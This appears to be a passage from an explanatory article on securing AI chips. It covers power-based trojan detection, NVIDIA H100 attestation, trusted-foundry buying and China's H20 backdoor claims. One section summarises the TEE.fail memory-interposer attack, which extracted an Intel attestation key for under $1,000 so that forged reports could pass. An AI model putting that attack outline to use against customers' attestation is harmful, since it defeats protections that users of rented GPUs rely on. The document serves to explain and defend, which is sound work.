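Extra gates draw current, so a buyer could measure a chip's power use and compare it with that of chips known to be good. The test takes minutes and leaves the chip intact. It is a reasonable way to catch a seller who has substituted a weaker or recycled chip.

Small trojans are much harder to detect because untampered chips also differ from each other. Suppose power use varies by about 5% between chips of the same type. The trojan in *HAMLOCK* added 3.39% to the power of the smallest accelerator tested and about 0.01% to that of the largest. Averaging over many chips reduces the variation, but to detect the extra power clearly, at three times the remaining uncertainty, a buyer would need about 20 of the smallest accelerators or more than two million of the largest.

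This calculation assumes a favorable case for the buyer, in which every chip in the batch has the trojan and the buyer knows exactly how much power a trojan-free batch draws. In practice, a slightly different production run could easily shift the average by more than 0.01%. Measuring timing doesn't help much either, since the weight-swapping trojan added no clock cycles.

The look-alike cells pose another difficulty because they replace existing gates without adding any. Dorschel and colleagues didn't try electrical or power measurements on them but expect detection to be very difficult. A trojan key doesn't add gates either, so a buyer has a better chance of finding it by comparing answers.

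### What a signed GPU report proves

NVIDIA offers attestation on data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data and programs from whoever runs the server. The signed statement covers the GPU's identity and firmware. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the process on the H100 from open-source code, patents and experiments.

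1. During manufacturing, each GPU gets a unique secret key in tiny fuses on the chip. NVIDIA signs a certificate for this key.
2. The customer's software, called the verifier, checks a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
3. The verifier requests a report. It also sends a random number, which the GPU includes in the report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. This prevents someone from reusing an old report.
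4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The verifier compares these hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version. If any of them differ, the GPU isn't in the expected state.

A buyer who does this learns that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA part running approved firmware with the expected security settings. The check would expose a cheap GPU with a false label or a card whose firmware a repair shop had modified. The protected mode also blocks the host computer from most of the GPU's memory, which should make it much harder to change a model's weights from below the software, as Eclypsium did.

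Attestation might also stop a foundry from selling surplus GPUs, since a chip without a valid certificate would fail it. But the secret key is put into the chip during manufacturing. If the contractor that does this also requests the certificates, it might be able to get some for chips that NVIDIA never ordered. Gu and colleagues don't describe how NVIDIA controls this.

The attestation report doesn't show that the circuit is free of tampering. Its hashes cover firmware and settings, and no equivalent hash exists for the transistors. If a foundry alters the multiplier in every chip of an order, each chip still gets a proper identity key, starts the approved firmware and signs a correct report. A sufficiently capable attacker could also alter the circuit that produces the report, since it is part of the same chip. And because the certificate chain leads back to NVIDIA, the report can't rule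 out malicious changes by NVIDIA itself.

The report also does not show where the GPU is or who owns it, so a smuggled GPU should pass as easily as any other. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature, from the data centre's owner, to link the report to a known place. Many accelerators have no comparable system, and even some of NVIDIA's consumer cards lack this one, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

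### Forging the report with cheap equipment

NVIDIA's system also depends on the server's main processor. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which produces its own signed report and communicates with the GPU. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server could forge the processor's report.

The first of these attacks, WireTap, became public on 30 September 2025. It targeted Intel servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack needed less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment to get a key that could sign false reports.

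In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and current Intel and AMD protections. They put a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the data passing through. They built the setup from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

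The recorded data is encrypted, but the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. When the processor signs something, it reads table entries that depend on the secret key. By matching the encrypted entries, the researchers worked out an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. The machine still had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which is supposed to mean that customers can trust it fully.

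With this key, the researchers could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. They presented an NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. The report was genuine, but the customer's work ran elsewhere without protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's system relies on the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, so breaking that anchor also breaks GPU attestation.

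Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind were already out of scope for its technology. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU's protections also don't cover someone who opens the package and probes the connections inside. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Some services now try to verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places.

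These attacks matter most to customers who rent a GPU they never see. A company that owns its server and keeps it in a locked room is at less risk, unless someone extracted the processor's key before delivery. A malicious distributor would have plenty of time to do that. The distributor would still need a way to send the company forged reports later, but the company could no longer rely on reports signed with that key.

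### Buying from a seller with records

The remaining option is to check the people who handled the chip. American defence contractors already have to do this. If an electronic part is still in production or in stock, they must normally buy it from the manufacturer, an authorised supplier or a firm that gets its parts only from those sources. If the part is no longer available from these sources, they may approve another supplier, but they take responsibility for the part's authenticity.

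Buying only from authorised distributors directly addresses the gray-market route. It also makes it harder for a foundry to sell surplus chips through a broker, since an authorised distributor should be able to trace each chip back to its designer. The buyer can ask the designer whether it made and sold a chip with the serial number on the label. But a label is weak evidence by itself, as the relabelled dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest, and a dishonest seller could copy the number of a real chip.

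Buyers can test parts with doubtful records using industry standards such as AS6171, from the engineering organisation SAE International. Its methods include examining the surface for signs of relabelling, X-raying the package, opening it to inspect the silicon and measuring electrical behaviour. These tests are good at finding old chips sold as new and cheap chips sold as expensive ones, but a surplus accelerator with a trojan key would probably pass them. An electrical test would catch it only if the test happened to include values that the wrong key corrupts.

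A buyer with enough influence can also choose who makes the chip. The US Trusted Foundry Program began as an arrangement between the Defense Department and IBM to secure a supply of military chips, and the department extended it to other suppliers in 2007. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, now accredits companies for particular steps, including design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing.

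A designer who trusts everyone in the factory doesn't need to lock the chip, and a chip without a lock can't have a trojan key. Accrediting the other steps also matters, because an honest foundry will still manufacture a trojan that is already in the design.

The programme is less useful for the newest AI chips. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's most advanced processors, has historically been outside it, and few military orders are big enough to justify a dedicated leading-edge factory. In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under a separate scheme, Secure Enclave, to expand production of advanced chips for defence. Commercial buyers generally have to accept the foundry that the chip's designer uses.

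### Can NVIDIA prove that the H20 has no backdoor?

A buyer who distrusts the chip's designer is in the hardest position. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", and Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that it also asked for "relevant proof materials".

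The regulator claimed that the H20 could be tracked and switched off remotely. According to CPO Magazine, it attributed this to unnamed security experts in the United States. Some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, which gave the suspicion some basis but wasn't evidence that the H20 already had one.

NVIDIA denied the claim at once. Within a week, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). He wrote that "there are no back doors in NVIDIA chips" and argued that a secret control would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. His main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

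These are good reasons for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, but they don't prove that it hasn't, and NVIDIA would have trouble proving it even if the post is entirely true. Chinese engineers could run millions of tests on an H20 without sending the one signal that activates a hidden function. An attestation report would carry NVIDIA's own signature, so relying on it would mean trusting NVIDIA. NVIDIA could hand over the layout for comparison with the chip, but that would reveal its most valuable designs, and a deliberate backdoor would be in the layout too.

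The regulator could prove its case by demonstrating one working backdoor, but to prove there is none, NVIDIA would have to account for billions of transistors and all the firmware. An independent laboratory with access to the design could make the denial more credible, and the post itself lists "independent validation" among the ways to make products secure. The laboratory would still have to work out what the circuits do, and China would have to trust the laboratory.

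The post also distinguishes a secret hardware control from optional software that the customer knows about and agrees to run. A suspicious customer can decline to install the software but cannot choose what is in the circuit.
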